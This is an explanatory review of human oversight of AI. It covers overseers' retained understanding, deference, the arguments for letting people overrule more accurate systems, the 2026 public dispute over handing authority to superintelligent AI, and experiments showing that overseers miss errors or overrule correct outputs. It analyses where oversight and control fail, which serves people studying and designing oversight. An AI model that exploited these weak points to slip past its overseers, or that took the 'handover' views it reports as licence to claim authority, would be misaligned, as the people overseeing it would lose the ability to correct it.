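Explanations may become less useful in future. Horvitz and West have warned in *Science* that AI may stay intelligible for only a short time. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes one way AI could become unintelligible in research, if AI systems form their own scientific communities around concepts that change faster than people can follow. People would then depend more on independent checks, where these exist, and on what they still know about the task.

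### A minimum that has to survive delegation

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who delegate work to AI must retain a minimum of task-relevant understanding for their oversight to remain meaningful. They call the minimum for a given role the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. It consists of three capacities, and strength in one cannot make up for the loss of another.

- **Verification:** the person can look for contradictions and unsupported steps in an output, and does not accept it because it sounds right.
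- **Reconstruction:** the person can rebuild the reasoning behind the task, under time pressure, when the system fails or misleads them.
- **Boundary awareness:** the person can recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and can stop or refer the case to someone else.

A radiologist with all three could spot that a flag conflicts with the images, work out the possible diagnoses without the tool, and recognise a scan too blurred for anyone to read safely. Lin and colleagues do not require her to do all her work unaided. They also do not expect software developers to memorise a programming language's syntax, as long as the developers can reason about what the code must always do and how it could fail.

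They are less clear about whether a person must be able to reconstruct the system's reasoning. They say that the threshold does not require reconstructing the full reasoning, but also that oversight depends on a person's ability to replicate it when the system is unavailable or wrong. Nobody could meet the second requirement for a neural network with millions of parameters. The proposal makes more sense if the person has to reconstruct the reasoning that the *task* calls for, such as inferring a bleed from a bright spot and a patient's symptoms, even if nothing in the network resembles that reasoning.

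Lin and colleagues expect people's understanding to fade because AI takes over the steps in which they used to exercise it. A doctor who receives a finished recommendation no longer has to list the alternatives or ask what evidence is missing. In routine cases, nobody notices what she has forgotten because the system makes up for it. When an unusual case arises, she needs to work out which assumption failed, but can't. A more accurate system could make this worse by giving her fewer errors to practise on.

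This differs from automation bias, which concerns how people behave when they see a recommendation. A doctor may accept a wrong output out of haste and still be able to work out the right answer when questioned. Another may distrust the system but no longer know enough to say what it got wrong. Warnings about overreliance might help the first doctor but not the second. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person can still tell whether to do so.

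The threshold is the weakest part of the proposal. Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses at a critical point rather than declining in proportion to lost understanding. Their position paper includes no experiment that locates such a point, and they leave the question of which capacities fade under which kinds of assistance to future research. If the decline is gradual, hospitals should still worry about it, but any pass mark they set for overseers would depend on how much risk they judge acceptable.

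### When an overseer may defer

Requiring overseers to retain an understanding of a system can seem excessive if the system is better at the task than they are. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when it is rational to accept an AI system's output over expert judgement. One answer is that the output of a reliably superior system should replace the user's own reasons. If a tool has been right more often than a radiologist who uses it, mixing her view into the result risks making it less accurate.

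Lange rejects this answer. Users may assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything they know. The system also shows no hesitation that would hint at a mistake. And a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output is left with no reasons of her own. On Lange's alternative, the output counts as a weighty reason *alongside* hers. She defers by default, but withholds or revisits her deference in four circumstances:

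- The case lies outside the system's validated domain, as a scan taken after surgery might.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a run of false alarms since an update.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- She has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider, such as an old scan showing the same calcium deposit.

Lange asks the overseer mainly to know the system's limits and notice what it has left out, while Lin and colleagues ask her to be able to do much of the reasoning herself. The two accounts give different advice when a radiologist has no extra information but reads the images differently from the tool. If the tool has a clearly better record on such scans, none of Lange's four circumstances seems to apply, because the radiologist has the same images as the tool and is not comparably reliable. On Lange's account, she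 should then defer. Lin and colleagues would have her treat the output as a hypothesis and try to refute it.

Lange makes this conflict rarer by setting strict conditions for deference. A system must show sustained accuracy in its domain, undergo continuing reliability checks and let users detect when one of the four circumstances arises. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet these conditions, though narrow medical imaging tools can come close after rigorous clinical validation.

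Lange also expects experts to keep their skills because they have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. This is doubtful, because a radiologist can find out whether a patient has had surgery, or when the vendor last updated the tool, without practising reading scans. If she defers unless she finds a reason like these, she may gradually stop being the comparably reliable colleague whose disagreement would count. She can apply Lange's rule to an output today, but to go on applying it she needs something like Lin and colleagues' minimum.

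### Judgements formed through the system

An overseer can retain plenty of knowledge and still be a poor check on a system if she acquired that knowledge from it. Baum and Laux distinguish two ways of judging with the help of AI, which differ by degree. In *complementary intelligence*, the person could in principle form the same judgement by independent means. For example, a judge weighs a risk score alongside the law, the facts of the case and her own impression of the defendant. In *hybrid intelligence*, the person's judgement could not have the same content without the system. For example, a surgeon using an augmented-reality display sees tissue boundaries that she could not otherwise perceive.

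Their intensive-care example shows how an overseer can move from one to the other without noticing. An early-warning system monitors patients and raises alerts by itself. A clinician oversees it and can change which patients come first, adjust the alarm thresholds or escalate a case the system missed. Over long use, the system's predictions reshape her sense of what a dangerous decline looks like. She may still override it often, but the sense of risk she relies on to do so now comes partly from the system.

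A clinician's check on an AI system weakens when her errors come to resemble the system's. Suppose the system misses one in ten patients whose condition is worsening, and the clinician would also miss one in ten on her own. If their errors are independent, both miss only one such patient in a hundred. If she has learned to overlook exactly the patients that the system overlooks, both miss one in ten, and she catches none of the patients the system missed. Mitchell and colleagues similarly demand that people who oversee AI agents be able to "independently see into the loop".

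Baum and Laux use the example to clarify a concept, and do not measure how far clinicians' judgement shifts. The benefits could outweigh the loss of independence if the system taught the clinician to recognise warning signs that she used to miss. But she would then care for patients better while being worse at catching this system's mistakes. Testing her without the system might not reveal the problem, because she would still miss what the system misses. The test would have to include patients whom the system gets wrong.

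The judge's independence is not guaranteed either. Baum and Laux cite Green and Chen, who found that algorithmic risk assessments can systematically alter people's decisions, sometimes making them less accurate or less fair, even when a person formally has to make the decision. A judge who sees the score before forming a view of the defendant may find it hard to tell afterwards which parts of that view are her own.

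## Why should people be able to overrule a system more accurate than they are?

Most of the good reasons to let people overrule a system more accurate than they are concern who is accountable for a decision, what an institution owes the person affected, and who chooses the system's aims. Few are about catching the system's errors. Each reason has a weak point, and some support much less than a right to overrule every output.

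### The case for the better decision

Suppose the head CT tool became more accurate than the radiologists who check it. When a radiologist and the tool disagreed about whether a scan showed a bleed, the tool would usually be right. If she overruled it every time they disagreed, she would cause more wrong diagnoses than she prevented. Some patients would die or undergo needless treatment as a result.

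In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) calls the general version of this argument the Better Decision Argument and finds it mainly in the work of the legal scholars Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese. They argue that each principle cited for a right to a human decision supports only a right to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. In their view, the remedy for a biased system is to fix it, since people are biased too. A human official can treat benefits claimants as numbers just as easily as an automated system can, and a quick automated answer may sometimes respect them more than a slow human one.

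Huq also points out that human judgement is involved even when nobody reviews the output, because developers have already built their judgements into the system. The question is then when people should judge. Developers, who judge in advance, cannot foresee everything. Cox's example is a self-driving car that copes with squirrels but not with kangaroos. A human driver might handle the kangaroo better, but squirrels are much more common, and drivers tend to swerve for them even though they shouldn't, so the car could still be safer overall.

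The argument is strongest if good outcomes are all that makes authority legitimate. The radiologist would then be entitled to overrule the tool only as long as she had an advantage over it. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the philosopher David Estlund rejects the inference from knowing better to having the right to rule, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietician may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to decide what he eats. This shows that accuracy isn't enough for authority, but not that the less accurate radiologist should have it, so her entitlement needs a separate argument.

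### Nine roles for a person

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles that lawmakers may want a person in the loop to fill. One person can fill several at once, and most of the roles do not depend on the person being more accurate than the system. The paper takes no position on whether people or machines should make decisions.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Does the person have to be more accurate than the system? |
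|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust the result to the case, counter bias | Yes, in the cases they change |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Only more accurate than a broken system |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No, but they need insight into it |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | No |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | No |
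| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Help people use the system and understand its results | No |

The Better Decision Argument is mainly an objection to the corrective role. Even there it has limits, because a system that is more accurate on average can still be worse in cases that a person can recognise. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, a doctor who knows this should adjust the estimate, even if she is no better than the system at calculating risks in general.

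The argument also assumes that someone has checked how accurate the system is. Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. When a person reviewed the accusations, the error rate was 44%, which is very high but less than half as high. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

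The other eight roles are mostly still justified when the system is more accurate than the person, but few of them require a right to overrule it. Crootof and colleagues note that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, whereas one who explains a decision needs insight into it but no power to change it. If the person is there only to take the blame, "mere powerless presence" may be enough. Anyone defending human authority therefore has to say which role they mean.

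Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals with an interest in keeping their jobs often present that interest as a concern about errors. Protecting doctors' jobs may be a worthy aim, but patients should know if it leads to worse diagnoses.

### Accountability, reasons and dignity

The argument from accountability is that people harmed by a decision need someone who can explain it and face consequences for it. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. An AI system cannot lose a licence or go to prison. Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that it lacks the consciousness that moral responsibility requires, so a clinician cannot transfer responsibility to it.

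Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, goes further and argues that no norm can bind current language models. Their training combines every value into a single score, so on this view they can only trade values off and never treat one as an absolute limit. But a model trained on a single score might still learn to treat some actions as off limits. Whether or not Sarma is right, someone still needs to answer to a patient.

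Accountability is fair only if the accountable person could have prevented the harm. Crootof and colleagues say that a person can legitimately bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Organisations can easily blame someone without giving her any of these. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone new navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed several safeguards. The display showed which station was steering in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and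 protects the system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Accountability also doesn't require anyone to review each output. A court could hold the hospital or the provider liable for all the CT tool's errors. That liability would give them a reason to insist on the power to suspend or change the tool, but they might sensibly forbid radiologists to overrule it in individual cases.

The duty to give reasons seems to favour people more directly. A prisoner denied parole needs to know why before he can accept or contest the decision. Cox argues that people in such cases want an "aligned explanation", in which the reasons that justify the decision are also the ones that produced it. Opaque systems often cannot provide this.

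However, Cox argues that conscientious judges often can't give an aligned explanation either. Suppose a judge is unsure which of two theories of interpretation is correct, but both favour the plaintiff. She rules for the plaintiff because the ruling is right on either theory, but her written opinion sets out only one. She has hidden nothing improper, yet a reader can't tell which theory she would follow if the two conflicted. If failing to give an aligned explanation disqualifies a machine, it should count against her as well.

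A weaker duty to give reasons could still support a right to overrule. A judge who has to write down why a sentence is justified may find that she can't justify the one the system recommends, and she then needs to be able to reject it. Otherwise she is only defending a decision she didn't make. Crootof and colleagues warn that a person's involvement may make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons for it are good. They cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although how the decision-maker had obtained the data mattered far more.

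The argument from dignity is that a machine that makes an important decision about someone reduces them to what the law professor Lee Bygrave calls their "data shadow". Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions. On the strong version, having a human decision-maker is itself a form of respect, which is hard to maintain when the official approves hundreds of cases without reading them. On the weaker version, the human matters because she does something useful, such as listening to the claimant's side of the story. This is more plausible, but it is again open to the Better Decision Argument, because a machine that listened better would show more respect.

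Dignity also matters much more in some decisions than in others. Crootof and colleagues point out that an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision about whether to shoot it down. They suggest that a defendant's claim to a human decision at sentencing might justify keeping a human judge, even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better.

### Who decides what counts as better?

Calling a system more accurate assumes that everyone agrees on what it should aim at. People mostly agree when the question is whether a scan shows a bleed, but not when it is how many harmless prisoners a parole board may keep in prison to prevent one violent crime. Better predictions won't settle that disagreement.

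Two philosophers whom Rost discusses explain why this calls for human authority. John Rawls held that political power must rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Jürgen Habermas held that legitimate law must come from deliberation among free and equal citizens. An AI system might someday meet Rawls's demand by offering excellent reasons that everyone can follow. But even if it worked out which law citizens would have agreed on, it would not meet Habermas's demand, because the citizens would not have deliberated.

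But disagreement about values is a better argument for letting legislatures set a system's aims than for letting officials overrule its outputs. If parole officers each overruled the risk tool according to their own values, they would replace one contested judgement with another. Similar prisoners would get different treatment, and nobody would have voted for the officers' values.

Uncertainty about what is right, which Cox calls *normative uncertainty*, is a separate problem. Even if one person had all the power and nobody disagreed with her, she might still not know what to do. Cox also distinguishes normative uncertainty, where people don't know what to want, from the problem of getting a machine to do what people intend. In a children's television programme, two children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts the children in the bin. The children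 knew what they wanted but failed to specify it.

Designers often respond by choosing the most plausible theory and building it into the system. Cox uses an imaginary judge called Chief Justice Robot to show why this is irrational. The robot's designers are unsure whether judges should decide cases by theory A or theory B.

- **Ignoring a safe option.** The designers are 51% confident in A, which permits a ruling for either side, and 49% confident in B, which permits only a ruling for the plaintiff. If the robot follows A alone, it may rule for the defendant and take a 49% risk of being wrong. A ruling for the plaintiff would be right on both theories.
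- **Ignoring the stakes.** The designers are 90% confident in A, which favours the defendant but treats the opposite ruling as a minor mistake. They are 10% confident in B, on which a ruling for the defendant is a huge mistake. If a minor mistake costs 1 and a huge one costs 100, the expected cost is 10 for a ruling for the defendant (10% of 100) and 0.9 for a ruling for the plaintiff (90% of 1). The robot should therefore rule for the plaintiff, although A is probably correct.

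The second example assumes that the mistakes in two different moral or legal theories can be measured on the same scale, which is controversial. There is also no obvious reason why only a person could do these calculations. Cox acknowledges that computer scientists are already developing systems that remain uncertain about their objectives, and human judges can be as dogmatic as a badly designed robot.

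Cox concludes that the important choice is how many cases to settle at once. For self-driving cars, the hard questions should probably be settled in advance, because there is no time to deliberate before a crash. Courts may exist partly to confront hard questions as they arise, which favours deciding case by case. Cox does not claim to know the right answer in general. Normative uncertainty may be the most durable defence of human authority, because a system could predict every consequence of a decision and leave people just as unsure which consequences to prefer. A right to overrule the system lets them revise an answer they no longer believe.

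### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is an attempt to say what human authority should achieve, beyond having someone with a finger on a button. The phrase became popular in debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it an influential analysis in 2018, with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them.
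- **Tracing:** the system's conduct traces back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and accepts that they answer for it.

A CT tool that reacts to the make of the scanner and not to blood fails the tracking condition, even on scans it happens to get right. Tracking concerns how the system behaves, so a system can satisfy it even when nobody is monitoring it. The condition is also compatible with the Better Decision Argument. If a hospital wants to find as many bleeds as possible and the tool finds more of them than the radiologists do, giving the tool more independence may make the whole process respond better to the hospital's reasons.

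The tracing condition does require understanding, because somebody has to combine cognitive oversight with responsibility. The hospital director has the authority to suspend the tool, but he doesn't satisfy the condition if he has no idea how it can fail. Nor do the provider's engineers if they understand the network but never considered that they might be answerable for what happens to patients. Not everyone who is allowed to overrule the tool has to meet the condition, so a well-informed safety officer could satisfy it for the whole hospital.

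Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose five requirements for meaningful human control of AI in medicine: clinical judgement comes first, nobody forces automation on clinicians, people can trace and explain outputs, patients know about the AI, and clinicians keep their authority. They draw on an argument by Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel that even when an AI system gives a highly accurate second opinion, the doctor still has to decide how it applies to her patient.

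This argument is persuasive when a decision depends on what the patient values. It is less persuasive when the question is only whether a scan shows a bleed, because putting the clinician's judgement first could mean more missed bleeds.

### Authority that people cannot follow

An accurate system might have authority of its own under the philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception*. On this view, an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A radiologist already has reason to find bleeds. If she would find more by following the tool, the tool seems to meet Raz's condition.

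Raz holds that the conception does not apply where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, as it may be when a patient chooses whether to undergo a year of painful treatment. Rost stresses that people don't have to understand the authority's reasoning but must be able to assess its track record independently. A hospital can do this for a CT tool by counting the bleeds it missed. It is much harder to see how citizens could do it for a superintelligent system that ran their economy if they could not work out what the alternatives would have achieved.

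Rost argues that theories of government have always relied on *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Most citizens cannot follow a central bank's models, but a legislature can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take back its powers. A superintelligent system, however, might understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it.

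Rost assesses this prospect on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct the system or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. Rost finds structural failures on four of them. Better institutions could probably limit the system's scope and make the arrangement more resilient, but Rost thinks two problems need new political theory.

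One argument for letting people overrule a more accurate system is that citizens cannot accept reasons they are unable to understand. Another comes from Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of anyone's *capacity* to interfere arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. On this definition, even a perfectly benevolent AI ruler dominates its subjects if they have no effective way to contest what it does.

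Rost's test is demanding, since a proposal that fails on any one of six dimensions is rejected, and existing institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly either. Rost's more practical finding is that safeguards that normally work independently start to fail together, because courts, auditors and legislatures all need to be able to tell when the system has gone wrong. If none of them can, giving another body the right to overrule the system adds little protection.

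On Raz's account, authority can shift towards whoever performs better. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) argues instead that the boundary of human authority should not move as capability grows. Even if an AI agent foresees the effects of a choice more accurately than the engineers do, the choice does not become the agent's to make, because the project's owners answer for its costs, its risks and its obligations to users. Their authority should, however, become easier to exercise.

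A simple model shows how human review falls short when agents make more changes than people can read. Suppose each change to a program relies on five pieces of knowledge about the project, each with a 5% chance of being out of date. About 23% of changes then rely on outdated knowledge (1 − 0.95⁵). Suppose also that reviewers can read 20 changes a day and spot 80% of these when they read them. If agents make 20 changes a day, about one that relies on outdated knowledge gets through. If they make 100, about 19 do, mostly because reviewers can't read the other 80 changes. Gholinejad therefore wants people to approve the main decisions and the agreements between teams, while automated checks compare every change with them.

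Gholinejad calls the claim about authority an opinion, and the paper presents the author's own software tool without measuring its effect. The proposal also assumes that the main decisions remain few and simple enough for people to judge. If Rost's worry came true even for those decisions, the engineers would still have the right to reject the agents' proposals but no good way of knowing when to do so.

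### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leading AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Mills attributes to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others the view that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, it becomes irrational or even unethical to refuse it control. This is the Better Decision Argument on a larger scale. Proponents compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

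Mills quotes Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

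Amodei replied on the day the report appeared. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Comparing the question to old arguments about autocracy, he argued that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

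Amodei's rivals said they were defending human agency. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed competitors of using such phrases for "commercial and political positioning" without changing what they build.

The stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. All three men reject government by AI, and all three companies are building systems that do more and more tasks. The harder problem is that some tasks are part of governing. A system that decides who receives a disability benefit does a whole task and also exercises public power over the claimant.

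Some people in the AI industry expect humans to hand over power to AI, but don't want it to happen. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he told a Harvard audience that people share the intuition that the handover is inevitable, not that it is good, and urged the audience to reject this consensus. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who did not want AI to rule but saw no other option after superintelligence, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Even if their prediction proved correct, it would not show that AI had any right to rule.

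Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that both sides avoid the difficult part. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that is neither worse than a handover nor too unstable to last, which is not building superintelligent AI. If that is right, companies would have to limit what they build to keep people in control, not just declare that people should be in control.

On 30 November the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives two main reasons: elected governments should shape the future of AI, and AI may soon be able to improve itself in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. Burnham quoted a letter from the government's AI Security Institute that described how far this self-improvement would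 go as "highly uncertain" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

Burnham proposed four guardrails for an international agreement. One is that AI should do what people want, and that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in", which requires both understanding and a right to intervene. The other three cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good.

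## Do overseers notice when an AI system is wrong?

People who oversee AI systems catch some errors, miss many others and overrule some correct outputs. In experiments, people working with an AI system do better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. An overseer can therefore make decisions better or worse, depending on how often she misses errors, how often she overrules correct outputs and how accurate the system is.

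### When overruling helps

Suppose the head CT tool says whether or not a scan shows a bleed, and the radiologist can reverse its answer. Three numbers determine whether she makes the answers more accurate:

- *a* is the tool's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct.
- *h* is her **hit rate**, the share of the tool's wrong answers that she overrules.
- *f* is her **false-override rate**, the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrules.

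The tool gets a share 1 − *a* of scans wrong. She corrects a share *h* of those, which adds (1 − *a*)*h* to the accuracy. She also changes a share *f* of the correct answers to wrong ones, which subtracts *af*. The change in accuracy is therefore (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 scans if she has a hit rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 5%.

| | Tool with 90% accuracy | Tool with 97% accuracy |
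|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the tool | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong answers she corrects | 60 | 18 |
| Correct answers she spoils | 45 | about 49 |
| Accuracy after her review | 91.5% | about 94% |

She is equally good at her job in both cases, but the better tool leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Her review raises accuracy only if *h*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold is 9 for a tool with 90% accuracy, about 32 for one with 97%, and 99 for one with 99%. Her *h*/*f* is 12, so her review stops raising accuracy once the tool is right about 92% of the time.

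Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which a hospital might not want to do. If leaving one of the tool's errors in place is *k* times as bad as wrongly overruling the tool, her review is worthwhile when *k*(1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*. With the 97% tool, *k* has to exceed about 2.7. The hospital should therefore keep her review if a missed error is three times as bad as a wrong override, even though the review makes the answers less accurate overall, but drop the review if a missed error is only twice as bad.

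Researchers can estimate *a*, *h* and *f*, for example by slipping known errors into the radiologist's queue, but they cannot determine by experiment what *k* should be. Choosing *k* requires a value judgement about how bad an untreated bleed is compared with a needless stay in hospital. The calculation therefore involves both forms of oversight. The radiologist's understanding largely determines how many errors she catches, but somebody must have the right to decide how much catching them matters. Using a single *k* is also a simplification. If she dismisses a correct flag, a bleed goes untreated, so the hospital might want her to be much more reluctant to overrule flags than reports of no bleed.

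### Doctors and a failing system

The formula treats *h* and *f* as fixed, but a good overseer would presumably become more suspicious if the system got worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, that tested whether doctors do. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also mismatched the audio and visual cues, which gave the physicians a further clue that something was wrong.

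The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

The physicians seem to have made both kinds of mistake. They scored 81% at first, when the system alone would have scored 90%, so they must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct answers. In the last block the system was always wrong, so physicians could be correct only by overruling it. They were correct about 58% of the time, close to the hit rate in the example above. Most of them never said that the system had got worse, so some must have repeatedly rejected its bad answers without concluding that it had failed. A physician who rejects a bad answer protects one patient, but could also protect later patients by reporting the failure.

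One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the system's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing that is often proposed for reducing automation bias. It didn't improve performance. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the system's answer first.

The study was so small that the gap could partly be chance, but cognitive forcing could also backfire. If there are only two possible answers and the system is always wrong, its answer matches a physician's exactly when she is wrong too. A physician who has already committed to a wrong answer then sees it falsely confirmed, and one who has committed to the right answer sees it contradicted. The technique might work better with a system that is usually right.

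The study tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The researchers call the results initial evidence. The system also failed much more abruptly than most do in practice. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, though doctors at work can also use the patient's symptoms and history. Neely doubts that a credit officer or a junior lawyer who approves an agent's output fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

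### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Teaching people about AI doesn't stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six cases and could consult a language model if they chose. Half of them received suggestions without errors, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

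The medical newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% diagnostic accuracy, while those given some erroneous suggestions averaged 73.3%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the three cases with errors was about 23 percentage points. Because every physician had been trained, the trial shows that training wasn't enough, but not whether it helped. AI-Rx concludes that automation bias is a problem of neurobiology, not education, but a difference in diagnostic scores can't show that.

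A doctor may notice that an AI system's output is wrong and still accept it. Overruling the system carries its own risks. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

Overseers also reject correct outputs. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. A physician who does this may also accept wrong suggestions that fit what she already believes. In the formula, a strong attachment to her first impression would raise her false-override rate and lower her hit rate.

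Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found two errors of this kind among radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Suppose a radiologist sees a bright spot and thinks it is probably a bleed. The tool then flags the same spot, and she becomes almost certain. But her judgment and the flag may rest on the same few points in the image, in which case the flag adds less evidence than she thinks.

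As a result, AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the case did. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless someone can correct these errors, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, rather than to a person with AI assistance. This seriously challenges oversight of individual outputs. It doesn't apply in the same way to oversight of the whole system, since someone still has to decide which cases the AI should get and check whether it handles them well.

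### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people with AI assistance to people working alone, and to whichever of the person and the AI did better alone. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding level of oversight, synergy, requires people with AI assistance to beat the second benchmark.

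The same researchers repeated the analysis two years later in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Both analyses express differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| People with AI assistance, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
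|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the person and the AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of +0.53 means that an average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The negative figures mean that, on average, either the person or the AI would have done better alone than the two did together. The pattern appeared first with mostly older systems and then with generative AI, which suggests that more capable models don't solve the problem by themselves.

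But the results vary widely between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, the most important factor was whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. The combination beat both when the person was better (*g* = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of these arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

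These averages are weaker evidence against human oversight than they look. Most participants were doing a task with help, not working as overseers prepared for the role by an organisation. The negative figure from 2026 also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Finally, a study that scores people on accuracy in effect sets *k* at 1. A hospital that thinks missed bleeds are much worse than false alarms could reasonably keep an overseer who catches more bleeds but lowers overall accuracy.

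### When overseers catch more errors

One set of experiments in the 2024 analysis shows how much the task matters. People had to judge different things each time, while the interface, participant pool and AI's accuracy stayed the same.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

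The people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%, even if they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The people judging hotel reviews must have wrongly rejected at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any errors. People can evidently oversee an AI well when they know the subject well enough to see its errors for themselves.

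But the AI was wrong on 27% of the images, far more often than a hospital would accept from a diagnostic tool. Frequent errors give people more to catch and more reason to check. If the AI were right 97% of the time and people still caught 63% of its errors, they would have to reject fewer than 2% of its correct answers to be of any use.

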